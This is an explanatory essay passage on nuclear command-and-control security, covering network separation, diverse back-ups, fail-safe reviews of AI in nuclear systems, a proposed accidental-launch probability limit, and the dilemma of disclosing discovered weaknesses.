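Separating nuclear from conventional networks is meant to keep wartime hacking from spilling into nuclear systems. The United States is moving toward both integration and separation. Its armed forces want to link their sensors and weapons in one network, while the Space Force is buying satellites for nuclear communications under a programme called Evolved Strategic Satcom, with other satellites carrying ordinary battlefield traffic. Separation is expensive because the country has to buy and maintain two sets of equipment, one of which sits mostly idle. Some connection between the networks usually survives, and in Schneider's framework an attacker who does get into a separate network is more tempted to plan a first strike.

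Diverse back-ups ease the fear of being disarmed. A government with several unrelated ways to send an order can treat an intrusion into one of them as a fault to repair, and has less reason to give launch authority to junior officers. The United States already has such back-ups, but the states that need them most, such as Pakistan and North Korea, can least afford them. A rival might also not want these states to have back-ups. The reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests suggests that Washington would rather be able to interfere with Pyongyang's weapons than have those weapons become more dependable.

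The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are periodic independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in a defence law of December 2021. The organisation wants new reviews to cover AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as in command systems. It also warns that old assumptions may no longer hold, including that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. Few people are qualified to carry out these reviews, because few AI developers or nuclear operators understand each other's field.

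A review of nuclear command systems would be easier to act on if it had a pass mark. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024), the analysts Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan propose one borrowed from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Governments would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and show that their systems, with or without AI, stayed below it. This approach suits equipment faults much better than hacking. Engineers can estimate how often a circuit card fails, but an intruder looks for failures they thought too unlikely to count, and next year's intruder may have a better AI model.

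When reviewers find a serious weakness, their government must decide whether to disclose it. Announcing the weakness invites intruders and alarms allies. If the government repairs the system in secret, a rival's intelligence agency may learn of the flaw but not the repair, and may tell its leaders in the next crisis that they have a way in.
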